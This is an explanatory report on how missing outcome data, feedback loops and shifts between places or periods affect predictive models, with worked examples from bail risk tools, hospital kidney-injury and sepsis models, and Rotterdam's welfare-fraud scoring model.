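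*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that the researchers used this method, contraction, to find that algorithms could do better than some judges, but describes it as a heuristic. The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar cases. It also credits the model with the 100 detentions that the lenient judge had already ordered, perhaps because of something only that judge saw. And it can't test a model that would release more people than the lenient judge did.

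Researchers can calculate a range for the share of defendants who would miss their hearing if the court released everyone, without guessing how the detained ones would behave. Of the strict judge's 1,000 defendants, 80 were released and missed their hearing, and 200 were detained. If all 1,000 had been released, between 80 and 280 would have missed it, which is 8 to 28 per cent. The lenient judge's records give a range of 10.8 to 20.8 per cent. If cases were assigned to the judges at random, and there are enough of them to ignore chance variation, the true rate must lie in both ranges. That rules out the 10 per cent that a model would learn from the strict judge's releases.

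Many studies of lenient and strict judges also assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order of risk and differ only in how much risk they will accept. Statistical tests often contradict this assumption, as do records from panels where several judges rule on the same case. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026) shows that the ranges can be calculated without this assumption, and that disagreement between judges can make them narrower.

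Suppose a third judge releases 850 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 120 of them miss their hearing. If all judges ranked defendants alike, the third judge would release only people whom the lenient judge would release, and at most 108 of them could miss a hearing. The third judge must therefore be releasing some people whom the lenient judge would detain. The 120 missed hearings raise the bottom of the range from 10.8 to 12 per cent.

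Kolesár and colleagues applied this reasoning to 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, counting either a missed hearing or a new arrest as misconduct. Among Black defendants, the misconduct rate was 32.9 per cent for those judges released, and would have been between 30.8 and 67.9 per cent for those they detained, had they been released. Among white defendants, the corresponding rates were 26.9 per cent and between 31.9 and 79.2 per cent.

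Even with nearly 600,000 cases, detained Black defendants may have been anywhere from about as risky as released ones to twice as risky. Sampling error widens the range for Black defendants to 20.9 to 86.3 per cent. Researchers can get a single figure by fitting a curve to the judges' results and extending it to a judge who releases everyone. Three such curves gave 56 to 68 per cent for detained Black defendants, but the answer depends on the curve's shape where there are no data.

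For some policies, the records alone give no information about misconduct among the people newly released. Kolesár and colleagues asked what would happen if the strictest nine tenths of New York's judges had to release as many people as the most lenient tenth. The possible misconduct rate among the people newly released ran from 0 to 100 per cent, because the judges might choose people whom no judge had released before. To narrow the range, they assumed a limit on how often judges disagree, using data from appeal panels in São Paulo. For Black defendants, the range narrowed to 44.9–58.0 per cent before allowing for sampling error. That result depends on the assumption that New York bail judges disagree about as often as Brazilian appeal judges.

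Ranges can still be enough to answer some questions. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) studied the 25 judges with the most cases. They used the outcomes of defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges to estimate a range for how risky each judge's detained defendants could have been. Accurate predictions, even combined with any private information the judges might have had, could not explain the decisions of at least 20 per cent of the 25. These judges distinguished too little between defendants at low and high risk of missing a hearing.

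Rambachan and Ludwig's finding depends on the assumption that judges may be more lenient for reasons in the record, such as a defendant's youth or a less serious charge, but not for reasons missing from it. A defendant with small children might be more likely to miss a hearing, and a judge might also think it worse to detain a parent. If the judge released parents for their children's sake, the test could wrongly count those decisions as poor prediction.

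### Trials and random releases

A court can also run an experiment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes one that randomizes whether a judge sees the AI's advice on a case and leaves every decision to the judge.

Suppose that judges without advice release 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 720 of those released come to court. Judges with advice release 820 of another 1,000, and 745 of those come. Because defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would come to court if released. The judges with advice released 25 more of these people, so they needlessly detained about 25 fewer. The court can calculate this difference without knowing how many needless detentions remain. There were also fewer missed hearings in the group with advice, 75 compared with 80.

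This calculation assumes that a defendant's behaviour depends on the judge's decision and not on whether the judge had advice. It also evaluates only the advice. D'Amour explains that for a system that would decide alone, the trial gives a range, which widens with the share of people whom judges detained but the system would release. Using both groups in the trial gives a narrower range than the 2017 approach did, because that approach relied on the single most lenient decision-maker.

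A field trial also reveals few new outcomes if judges ignore the system's advice. Steging and Zbiegień cite a large one in which risk scores had little effect on whom judges detained.

The most direct way to get the missing outcomes is to release some people by lottery. If the strict judge released 50 of the 200 detained defendants at random, about 20 would miss their hearing. The court could then estimate the rate of missed hearings for such defendants at 40 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. For all 1,000 people with this file, the range would narrow from 8–28 per cent to about 13–19 per cent.

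The lottery requires no theory of how judges think. It would free about 30 people who would come to court, but it would also add about 20 missed hearings. A court may find it hard to defend a lottery for people whom its judge considers risky. A lender can more easily estimate what the experiment would cost. IBM Research (2021) proposed a method for such decisions that weighs the cost of accepting uncertain cases now against the value of better decisions later.

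### When a system produces its own training data

Once a model makes the decisions, it also determines which outcomes its developers can use to retrain it. This makes some errors last longer than others. If a lender's model scores a group too high, the lender grants the loans, sees the defaults and can correct the scores. But the lender refuses the loans if the scores are too low, so it gets no evidence of its mistake.

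Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that this error can be as large as the model's settings allow. In their example, a lender's applicants are 90 per cent type A and 10 per cent type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one weight, which can't be negative. The model adds it to type B's score and subtracts it from type A's. With a weight of zero, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance of repayment for everyone, which is just enough for a loan.

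If the lender knew everyone's outcome, training would set the weight to zero. But suppose the lender starts with a weight slightly above zero. The model then puts type A's chance of repaying just below 50 per cent, so type A gets no loans. All the repayment records now come from type B, and they are all good, so retraining raises the weight as far as the developers allow. If the limit is 5, the model gives type B a 99.3 per cent chance of repaying and type A a 0.7 per cent chance.

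The applicants' behaviour never changed in this example, so the missing outcomes alone caused the error. Valdrighi and colleagues designed the example to show that such an error is possible. Because its model is very rigid, the example provides little evidence of how common the error is.

They also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. Here people did react to the model, because its decisions changed their credit scores. A more cautious method came closer to the model the lender would have built with full information than training only on the outcomes of accepted applicants did. Reusing data from earlier rounds did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants alone.

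The cautious method gives each refused applicant a range of possible repayment rates and trains the model against the worst case. The range comes from accepted applicants with similar credit scores. In the simulation, it narrowed to between about 16 and 24 per cent for the average refused applicant.

To calculate the range, a lender must know how quickly repayment rates can change as credit scores change, but it can't fully learn this from accepted applicants. In their main experiments, Valdrighi and colleagues gave the model the correct value. Values up to 50 per cent too high or too low made almost no difference to the model's losses. In another experiment, they estimated the value from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

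A court that labels detention as a failure to appear could create an even more direct loop. The model recommends detention, the judge agrees, and the next training set records a missed hearing even though the defendant didn't miss one. Steging and Zbiegień warn that such labels could reinforce the original risk estimates each time developers retrain the model. Milder measures can distort the record too. If weekly reporting persuades a defendant to come to court, but the file records only the appearance, the next model may learn that similar defendants need no supervision.

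## What happens when a system is used in a place or period its data did not cover?

Even if the city court had recorded every outcome, its files would describe only one city over five years. Another court may see a different mix of defendants, or the link between the recorded facts and the outcome may differ, so that people with identical files miss hearings more or less often there than in the city. The same two changes also occur over time within a single court, where they are called data drift and concept drift.

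A system can still predict every case correctly when a new place or period brings a different mix of cases. Its predictions become wrong when the same facts lead to different outcomes than they did in the training data. The score that most studies report is a poor way to tell which of these changes has happened.

### What the AUROC measures

That score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC. It is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who missed a hearing than to a randomly chosen person who came, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. For example, a model might give scores of 70, 50 and 30 to three people who missed a hearing, and 60, 40, 20 and 10 to four who came. It ranks 9 of the 12 possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

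The AUROC depends only on the ranking. If the developers halved all seven scores, it would still be 0.75, but with a threshold of 50 per cent the model would no longer flag anyone. Calibration is whether the scores are at the right level. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 40 per cent of the people with a score of 40 per cent go on to miss a hearing.

A very simple model might use only whether a defendant has missed a hearing before. In the city, 40 per cent of defendants who have missed a hearing miss the next one, compared with 10 per cent of those who haven't, and the model scores the two groups 40 and 10. The table compares the city with a port town where a larger share of defendants have missed a hearing before. It also shows the city after the court starts sending text-message reminders, which halve the rate of missed hearings in both groups.

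| | Defendants with an earlier missed hearing | Miss the next one, with and without an earlier one | Overall rate | Model's scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 in 3 | 40% and 10% | 20% | Correct | 0.71 |
| Port town | 2 in 3 | 40% and 10% | 30% | Correct | 0.66 |
| City with reminders | 1 in 3 | 20% and 5% | 10% | Twice the true rate | 0.69 |

In the port town the scores are still correct, but the AUROC falls because most of the people who come to court there have also missed an earlier hearing. In the city, reminders make all the scores badly wrong, but the AUROC hardly changes. Readers of a study that reports only the AUROC could therefore worry about the port town and miss the problem in the city.

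The port town's scores are correct only because the city's files included many people of both types. If the town had a type of defendant missing from those files, the model would have to extrapolate.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points-based tool that many US courts consult when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It scores each person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a hearing and on the risk of a new arrest, and adds a flag if the risk of violence is high. Its developers wanted it to work in many places. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, they gathered 1,515,051 cases and studied the 746,525 in which a court had released the defendant. The cases came from 189 counties and cities in seven states and from the 94 federal court districts. From 960 possible risk factors, the developers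 kept the nine that best predicted outcomes across jurisdictions, so they were unlikely to keep a factor that worked in only one county.

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, according to *Implementing the PSA* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the tool. Of these four, only Kentucky is among the seven states that supplied data. The federal district data cover the other three, but federal courts handle different crimes. New Mexico, also not among the seven, began using the PSA in Bernalillo County in 2017 and had extended it to 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025.

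Researchers have tested the tool in several places outside the seven states. The table combines results from *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) with others summarised in APPR's *PSA Research*.

| Place | Missed a hearing | AUROC, missed hearing | AUROC, new arrest | AUROC, violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton County, Georgia | 16% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
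| Thurston County, Washington | 24.5% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Pierce County, Washington | 32.5% | Under 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| First District, New Mexico | 35.0% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Thirteenth District, New Mexico | 21.1% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Criminal justice researchers commonly call an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 fair and one above 0.71 good, whereas in medicine the conventional threshold for "good" is 0.80. The figures for violence in New Mexico are low partly because Severson and colleagues tested a flag that sorts people into only two groups, which tends to produce a lower AUROC than a scale with several points, as tested in the Georgia and Washington studies.

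A 2018 study of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Kentucky, where its developers had data, found AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.70. Results from New Mexico are about the same for missed hearings and new arrests, and those from Fulton and Pierce counties are somewhat lower. So the PSA seems to rank defendants about as well in some places its data did not cover as it does in Kentucky, but less well in others.

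The same score goes with different outcomes in different places. In New Jersey, 53 per cent of people with the top score for new arrests faced a new charge while on release. In the two New Mexico districts, 40 per cent of people with that score had a new arrest or charge. Within New Mexico, the rate of missed hearings is 14 percentage points higher in the First District than in the Thirteenth. The average score for that risk is also higher in the First District, at 3.15 compared with 2.66. Across both districts, each extra point on the scale goes with about 9 more missed hearings per 100 people, so the higher scores account for only 4 or 5 of the 14 percentage points. The rest seems to come from things that the PSA doesn't record, which might include court procedures, transport or the way clerks keep records.

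Judges see the score but not the local rate behind it. Each jurisdiction has its own table that turns scores into recommended release conditions, so a court that knows its local rates can account for them.

A court needs good local records to learn those rates, and New Mexico's are poor. Severson and colleagues received 53,268 cases from six districts but could use only 10,872, from two districts. At least 40 per cent of the cases lacked a jail release log, and many of the existing logs were handwritten or badly scanned. The four excluded districts included the Eleventh, which began using the PSA in 2020 and had supplied the most cases. Race was missing for 65 per cent of the cases they kept, so they couldn't check whether the PSA worked equally well for each racial group. They still recommend that New Mexico courts continue to use it.

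Bernalillo County is the one place in New Mexico with repeated tests. A 2021 study of 10,289 felony cases found AUROCs of 0.64 for missed hearings, 0.64 for new arrests and 0.57 for violence. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) found AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.69 in 22,387 cases, with poor results for the violence flag among Black defendants. These results are reassuring about the ranking, but they are a weak test of change over time because the later study's cases start in July 2017 and so cover nearly all of the earlier study's period.

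The 2024 study also found almost no connection between a defendant's age and new arrests in Bernalillo County, although the PSA gives points for youth. Severson and colleagues found that age was the most important predictor of new arrests in the First and Thirteenth districts. The two studies used different methods, but their results may mean that the link between age and arrest differs between neighbouring districts.

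### Zombie predictions

Many states adopted risk assessment tools as part of a wider reform of bail. In their 2018 article *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson argue that this leads to "zombie predictions". The tools are trained on data about how often people missed hearings or were arrested under the old bail rules, but the reforms reduce those risks, for example through court reminders. Because the tools have no data on the effects of the reforms, they overestimate the risk, and judges may detain people who would now come to court.

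Research summarised in APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* makes the mechanism plausible. One survey covered people jailed for missing court in Kentucky and Utah. Among those who gave a single reason for their absence, 32 per cent had not known about the hearing, 28 per cent lacked transport and 19 per cent forgot. Reminders or free rides could help people in all three groups.

Jail before trial may itself make people more likely to fail, meaning to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Another study compared people held for more than a week with people held for a day or less, and estimated that detention raises the odds of failure by about 50 per cent. If 20 per cent of a group would fail after a quick release, about 27 per cent would fail after more than a week in jail. A tool trained on data from a system that released people slowly would overestimate failure rates in a system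 that releases them quickly.

But reform can also raise the recorded risk. When Cook County, Illinois, required judges to set affordable bail, they imposed more restrictive conditions of release. A study of one such condition, drug testing, found that the people tested were more likely to be arrested again. A tool built on data from before such a change might underestimate the risk.

Changes in overall rates after reforms were also mixed. In Lucas County, Ohio, the share of released people who missed a hearing fell from 30 to 24 per cent after the county adopted the PSA along with other changes, and the share arrested again fell from 20 to 15 per cent. In Harris County, Texas, the rate of repeat arrests in misdemeanour cases stayed at around 23 per cent after the county ended cash bail for most of them, while the share of people who avoided jail before trial rose from under 40 to about 90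 per cent.

The rate of missed hearings can stay the same even when a reform has reduced risk. Suppose a court used to release 700 of every 1,000 defendants, and 20 per cent of those released missed a hearing. After a reform it releases 800, and the rate is still 20 per cent. If 40 per cent of the extra 100 would have missed a hearing under the old rules, the expected rate for all 800 was 22.5 per cent, so the reform reduced risk. If the extra 100 were no riskier than the others, the reform did not change the risk.

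The favourable AUROCs from Georgia, Washington and New Mexico do not answer Koepke and Robinson's argument, because reminders that halved everyone's risk would leave the AUROC almost unchanged. A better test would compare people with the same PSA score before and after a reform. *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Porter, Redcross and Miratrix, 2020), a brief for the research organisation MDRC, recommends frequent checks because reforms take time to have their full effect and change both who is assessed and how courts supervise people. A test on early data may therefore be out of date within a few years.

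### Hospital models away from home

Hospital studies often give a more direct comparison because they report a model's AUROC both where researchers built it and elsewhere. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, one or two days ahead. Seven of the studies tested a model both on data similar to its training data and on data from other hospitals or later periods.

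| Patients | AUROC at home | AUROC elsewhere or later |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care; China, US and Netherlands | 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Intensive care; Taiwan | 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| General wards; several hospitals in China | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| General wards; one hospital in China | 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Children; two hospitals in China | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Intensive care; US | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.84 |
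| Intensive care; China and US | 0.72 | 0.58 and 0.80 |

In five of the seven studies, the model never scored higher in outside tests than in its original setting. The only exception mentioned in the review's text is the model for children, which had a small outside test group. However, the last model in the review's table also scored higher in one outside test, at a Chinese hospital.

Some of the losses in performance probably have little to do with place. Bakhit and colleagues took the best model from each study, and the best of several results is usually a little too high by chance. The model that scored 0.94 where it was developed was trained on equal numbers of patients with and without kidney injury, which may have inflated its score.

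The problem was already known from two older models. One, made by Epic, a US company whose software stores many hospitals' patient records, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before use.

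The sepsis model's low score in Michigan may not have been mainly due to the patients there. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) also tested the model in Michigan and found that it did little better than guessing when only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, were counted. The model may partly have detected that doctors already suspected sepsis, in which case it would have had this weakness at any hospital.

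In 2019, DeepMind used the records of 703,782 US veterans to build a model that predicts kidney injury. It predicted 55.8 per cent of cases up to two days ahead, but 94 per cent of the patients were men. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Model across Health Systems*, rebuilt key parts of the model and tested it on veterans and at a large academic hospital. The rebuilt model did worse on women in both places. Updating it with the hospital's records, which were balanced between men and women, largely closed the gap there. The gap remained among veterans, so a shortage of women's records may be only part of the explanation.

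A high AUROC in a new place does not guarantee that a model's threshold will work there as intended. In *Development and external validation of a machine learning model*, Zappalà, Alfieri and colleagues (2024) used records from Boston and Amsterdam to predict which patients with kidney injury would remain at the most severe stage for about three days or more. They chose a threshold at which the model identified 80 per cent of these cases in the Boston and Amsterdam records. At the same threshold, it identified 93 per cent of cases in records from 139 US centres, where the AUROC was 0.94, and 73 per cent in records from 16 Italian centres, where the AUROC was 0.85.

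In Italy, 43 per cent of the alarms were correct, compared with 24 per cent in the US, because the condition was over three times as common among the Italian patients. If 10 per cent of patients had had the condition in both countries, the figures would have been 27 per cent in Italy and 37 per cent in the US. The Italian records also lacked many of the measurements that the model uses, so the weaker results there may be due more to missing data than to differences between the patients.

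### A cancer model in intensive care

A model does not always perform much worse on a population very different from the one it was trained on. *Validation of a cancer population derived AKI machine learning algorithm* (Scanlon, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a model that predicts kidney injury up to 30 days ahead. The Christie, a cancer hospital in Manchester, had trained the model on the blood tests of 48,865 of its patients. The test used records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, among whom kidney injury is much more common.

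The AUROC was 0.881 in Manchester and 0.821 in Boston. Within the Boston data, it was 0.836 for blood tests from patients not yet diagnosed with cancer and 0.801 for tests after a cancer diagnosis. The model was trained only on people with cancer, but it did slightly better on people without it. It relies heavily on changes in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The link between creatinine and kidney failure probably depends little on why the person is in hospital. Similarly, Zappalà and colleagues found that a version of their model that used only creatinine reached 0.91 in the US data and 0.83 in the Italian data, close to the full model.

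Changing the definition of kidney injury lowered the model's AUROC more than moving the model to Boston did. Scanlon and colleagues had used the British health service's definition at both hospitals. When they switched to an international definition for the Boston patients, the AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.752. A hospital that adopts a model from another country may therefore get worse results simply because its doctors define kidney injury differently.

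The Boston test also covers only some of the patients there. Of 273,356 people with at least one relevant blood result, the model could make a prediction for only 28,498. Most of the others had never had a total protein test, which the model needs and the Christie orders routinely. Doctors in Boston presumably ordered it for particular reasons, so the patients who had it may not be typical.

### Testing and adjusting a model locally

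In a local revalidation, a court or hospital scores its own past cases and compares the scores with what happened. It can calculate the AUROC to check the ranking, tabulate the outcome rate at each score to check the calibration, and count the errors at the threshold it plans to use. In the New Mexico districts, the share of defendants who missed a hearing rose from 10.0 per cent at a score of 1 to 50.0 per cent at 5 and 51.5 per cent at 6, so a judge there has little reason to treat a 6 more severely than a 5.

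Only two of the 13 studies in the review by Bakhit and colleagues formally assessed calibration. One was *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which developed the Taiwanese model in the table. The model overestimated risk even at the hospital that supplied its training data. Across the four other test hospitals, the share of patients with kidney injury ranged from 24.9 to 67.2 per cent, so scores that were about right at one could easily be far off at another.

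The right fix depends on what the test finds. If the ranking is good but the threshold catches too few cases, the hospital can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. If all the scores are too high, as in the city with reminders, it can rescale them. If the link has changed for only one fact, rescaling won't help, and developers have to refit the model's weights on local cases. In one of the Chinese studies in the review, a model with 20 inputs did fairly well at five other hospitals and improved further after local refitting. Bakhit and colleagues conclude that simple models and local adjustment matter more for use elsewhere than complex designs do. This is a reasonable judgement, but too few studies have examined calibration to establish it.

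All these steps need enough cases. In New Mexico, 710 people had the top score for missed hearings, so chance alone could shift their rate by about 4 percentage points either way. With 70 people, the margin would be about 12 points. Los Alamos County had 74 PSA assessments across all scores, too few to check the tool on its own cases.

A local test also has limits. Courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release. In hospitals, if doctors act on an alarm and prevent the injury, the alarm looks false in the record. Even a good result shows only that the model predicts well. None of the 13 kidney studies tested whether the model's alarms improved patients' health.

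### Adding another site's records

A small county could combine its records with those of its neighbours. If facts and outcomes are related in the same way everywhere, the extra cases make the model's estimates more precise. If the relationship differs between counties, a model without the courthouse as an input gives people with identical files the same blended score, which is wrong for each county. A model without gender as an input makes the same error with men and women. Adding the courthouse as an input lets the model learn each county's rate, provided each county has enough cases.

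Pooling data from several sites can also teach a model to recognise the site. For example, two hospitals might each contribute 100 chest X-rays, with pneumonia in 30 of the patients at the first and 5 at the second. Each hospital's machine leaves its own mark in the corner of the image. A model that used only the mark would have an AUROC of 0.5 at each hospital, which is no better than chance and useless to a doctor. On the combined images it would score 0.72, because most of the patients with pneumonia come from the first hospital.

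In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on X-rays from one hospital with models trained on X-rays from two. In 43 per cent of the settings they tried, adding the second hospital lowered accuracy on the group that the model served worst. They traced the drop to marks in the X-rays that revealed the hospital and so became associated with disease. Accuracy could fall even when the added hospital made the training data more like the test data.

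The same effect can inflate a test result. Severson and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.713 for missed hearings across their two New Mexico districts, just reaching the level they call good, but only 0.704 in the First District and 0.700 in the Thirteenth. The combined figure is higher than either because First District defendants have both higher scores and more missed hearings, so the ranking looks better when it includes comparisons between people from different districts, which a judge never makes.

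Hospitals that can't share patients' records can still train a model together. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the weights to a central server, which combines them and sends the new version back for another round. Huang and colleagues did this with five Taiwanese hospitals for 30 rounds, using records from 2018 and 2019, and tested the result on patients from 2020. At four of the hospitals, the joint model did slightly better than the model originally developed at the fifth. But the joint model had also learned from those four hospitals' patients, so the gain may come from each hospital's own records and not from training with the others. Each hospital could test this by comparing the joint model with one trained on its own records alone.

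## What did the welfare-fraud models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam learn from?

Rotterdam and Amsterdam both trained models on the results of past welfare checks, another case of selective labels, and used the models to choose whom to check next. Rotterdam's records contained almost no young people, and both cities' records heavily overrepresented problem cases.

### Rotterdam's ranking of welfare recipients

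About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, too many for the city to interview regularly. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to help choose whom to re-examine. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over in 2018 and retrained the model every year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent almost two years obtaining the version used in 2020 and 2021 and then analyzed it.

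Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and about 20 measures of language. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the inputs came from caseworkers' judgements, such as whether a person could convince others. Some of these were crude. For example, the model coded any written comment on a person's attitude as 1 and a blank field as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

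The model combined these inputs in 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine yes-or-no tests, such as whether the person was a woman, and ended in a number. Each new tree was built to correct the errors in the earlier ones. The model added up the numbers and converted the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and usually investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people from about the top tenth of the list.

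Some of these people only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there. Hundreds of the people investigated because of high scores lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

### How the city had chosen the people in its records

The training data described 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The label recorded whether the investigator found a violation, but not whether the violation was fraud or an honest mistake on a form, so the model could not learn to tell the two apart.

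Lighthouse Reports found that the city had picked people to investigate through random samples, anonymous tips and themed investigations, in which it might check all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. In its reply to the journalists, the city listed random samples, themed investigations and the model's earlier selections, but not tips. Its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, declined to give Pulitzer Center details of how the city had selected the people in the data.

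The mixture can create a pattern that doesn't exist among recipients as a whole. Suppose that 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women on welfare have broken a rule. An office checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It also checks 200 women at random and finds 40 violations, then checks another 800 women after tips from neighbours and finds 400. A model trained on these records learns a violation rate of 44 per cent for women and 20 per cent for men.

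Only some kinds of selection do this. A tip is usually based on something the file doesn't contain, such as a partner's car outside the house every night, just as the judge in the bail example relied on family support. A themed check of men in one postcode uses only facts in the file, so a model with sex and postcode as inputs can still learn the right rate for those men. A new model can also learn the right rate for people whom an earlier model selected, as long as it uses the same inputs. In Rotterdam, only 70 per cent of the inputs in the 2017–2018 version were still in use in 2020–2021.

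Selection by the model causes a different problem, because the office gets few new records on people with low scores. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues raised this danger in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), an advisory report for the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit. They recommended that cities combine such models with random samples and selection by experts to break feedback loops.

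About half of the people in the training data had a violation on record. When Rotterdam chose people at random, it found violations in only about 21 per cent of cases. The cases from other sources must therefore have had a rate above 50 per cent, unless the developers removed some of the people without violations. In either case, the model's average score would be too high.

Rotterdam used the scores only to rank people, so the error changes the ranking only if the excess is greater for some groups than for others, as in the example with the tips.

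### Fifty-two people under 27

People under 27 made up 6.93 per cent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, but only 52 of the 12,707 records in the training data, or 0.4 per cent. A proportionate sample would have included about 880. The city was using those 52 records to help score about 2,000 young people.

Even if the 52 had been a random sample of young recipients, they would have been too few to learn from reliably. If half of them had a violation, the true rate among young recipients could easily have been 14 percentage points higher or lower, compared with about 3 points for a sample of 880. The model also had to learn how age combines with gender, language and family, and it had only a handful of young people for each combination. If many of the 52 came from a single themed investigation, the model could have learned little from them about young people elsewhere in the city.

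The city's own evaluation found that age was also the most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next one. Lighthouse Reports changed only the ages in the records and found that the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, with the highest scores for the youngest. For this reason, it calls the shortage of young people "particularly alarming". Pulitzer Center goes further and attributes the model's higher scores for young people to the tiny sample.

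The second claim is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. A model of this kind gives weight to an input that helps it fit many training cases, so 52 people out of 12,707 can't make age the most important of 315 inputs. Scores also fell steadily with age across the whole range. The model must have learned most of this pattern from people over 27 and extended it to the young. For example, a tree that tests whether someone is under 35 gives a 22-year-old the same number as a 34-year-old.

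The pattern may or may not hold for people in their early twenties. The city had few records of them and so had little basis for their scores, but that doesn't show that the scores were too high. To find out, someone would have to compare their scores with the results of random checks on them.

### What the journalists could test

The journalists couldn't make that comparison. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 requests for information across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city later handed over the model, but refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead. It had accidentally left the underlying records, without names, in the code of the page that displayed the charts. These records had no labels and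 didn't show how the city had selected each person.

The journalists used the records and the model to measure who got high scores. In the unaltered records, parents were almost 1.7 times as common among people above the high-risk threshold as in the data as a whole. To isolate the effect of gender, they scored two copies of the records, one with everyone listed as a man and the other with everyone listed as a woman. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to land in the high-risk group. When they did the same with language skills, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to land in that group as people with good Dutch.

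The two methods can give different answers. Changing the data to make everyone a parent of one child increased the number of people in the high-risk group by only 9%, so most of the excess among real parents came from other characteristics that go with having children. The effects of several characteristics can also add up. Data in which everyone was a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high-risk people as data in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

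Without the labels, the journalists could not calculate how often the model flagged women or migrants who had done nothing wrong, or whether these groups had more violations. Some of the invented people were also implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The high-risk threshold came from the training data, where scores were higher than in the city. With an estimate of the city's real threshold, the share of migrant mothers rated high-risk rose from 26 to nearly 50 per cent.

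The evidence on the model's overall accuracy is better. An internal evaluation found it 50 per cent better than random selection. If random checks find 21 violations per 100 people, the model would find about 32. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at the city's performance curve and called the model "essentially random guessing". But the city wrote in a review of privacy risks, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), that from 2018 to 2021 the model's selections led to more ended benefits and more repayments than random or themed ones did. Both can be true, since a model can be clearly better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it selects.

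### The city's reply and its second attempt

Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings. It said its own tests had found similar bias, that it had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and that no such model could be entirely free of bias. It also agreed that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background. The city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that an input on low literacy could lead to biased results.

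The city objected to the word "fraud". In a letter to its council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), it described a re-examination as a periodic interview that mostly finds errors. It wrote that fraud investigations start from a specific tip or report and have never used an algorithm. If the city kept the two processes as separate as this suggests, few tips would have entered the training data, and the example of the neighbours' tips would matter less. But El Aazani and colleagues point out that people may experience the invitation to a re-examination as an accusation.

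The model almost certainly used age as an input, although the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, states that it did not. The model that the journalists received used age, and the city's own evaluation ranked age first among the inputs. El Aazani and colleagues also included age when they reviewed the inputs that Rotterdam had used, and considered it acceptable.

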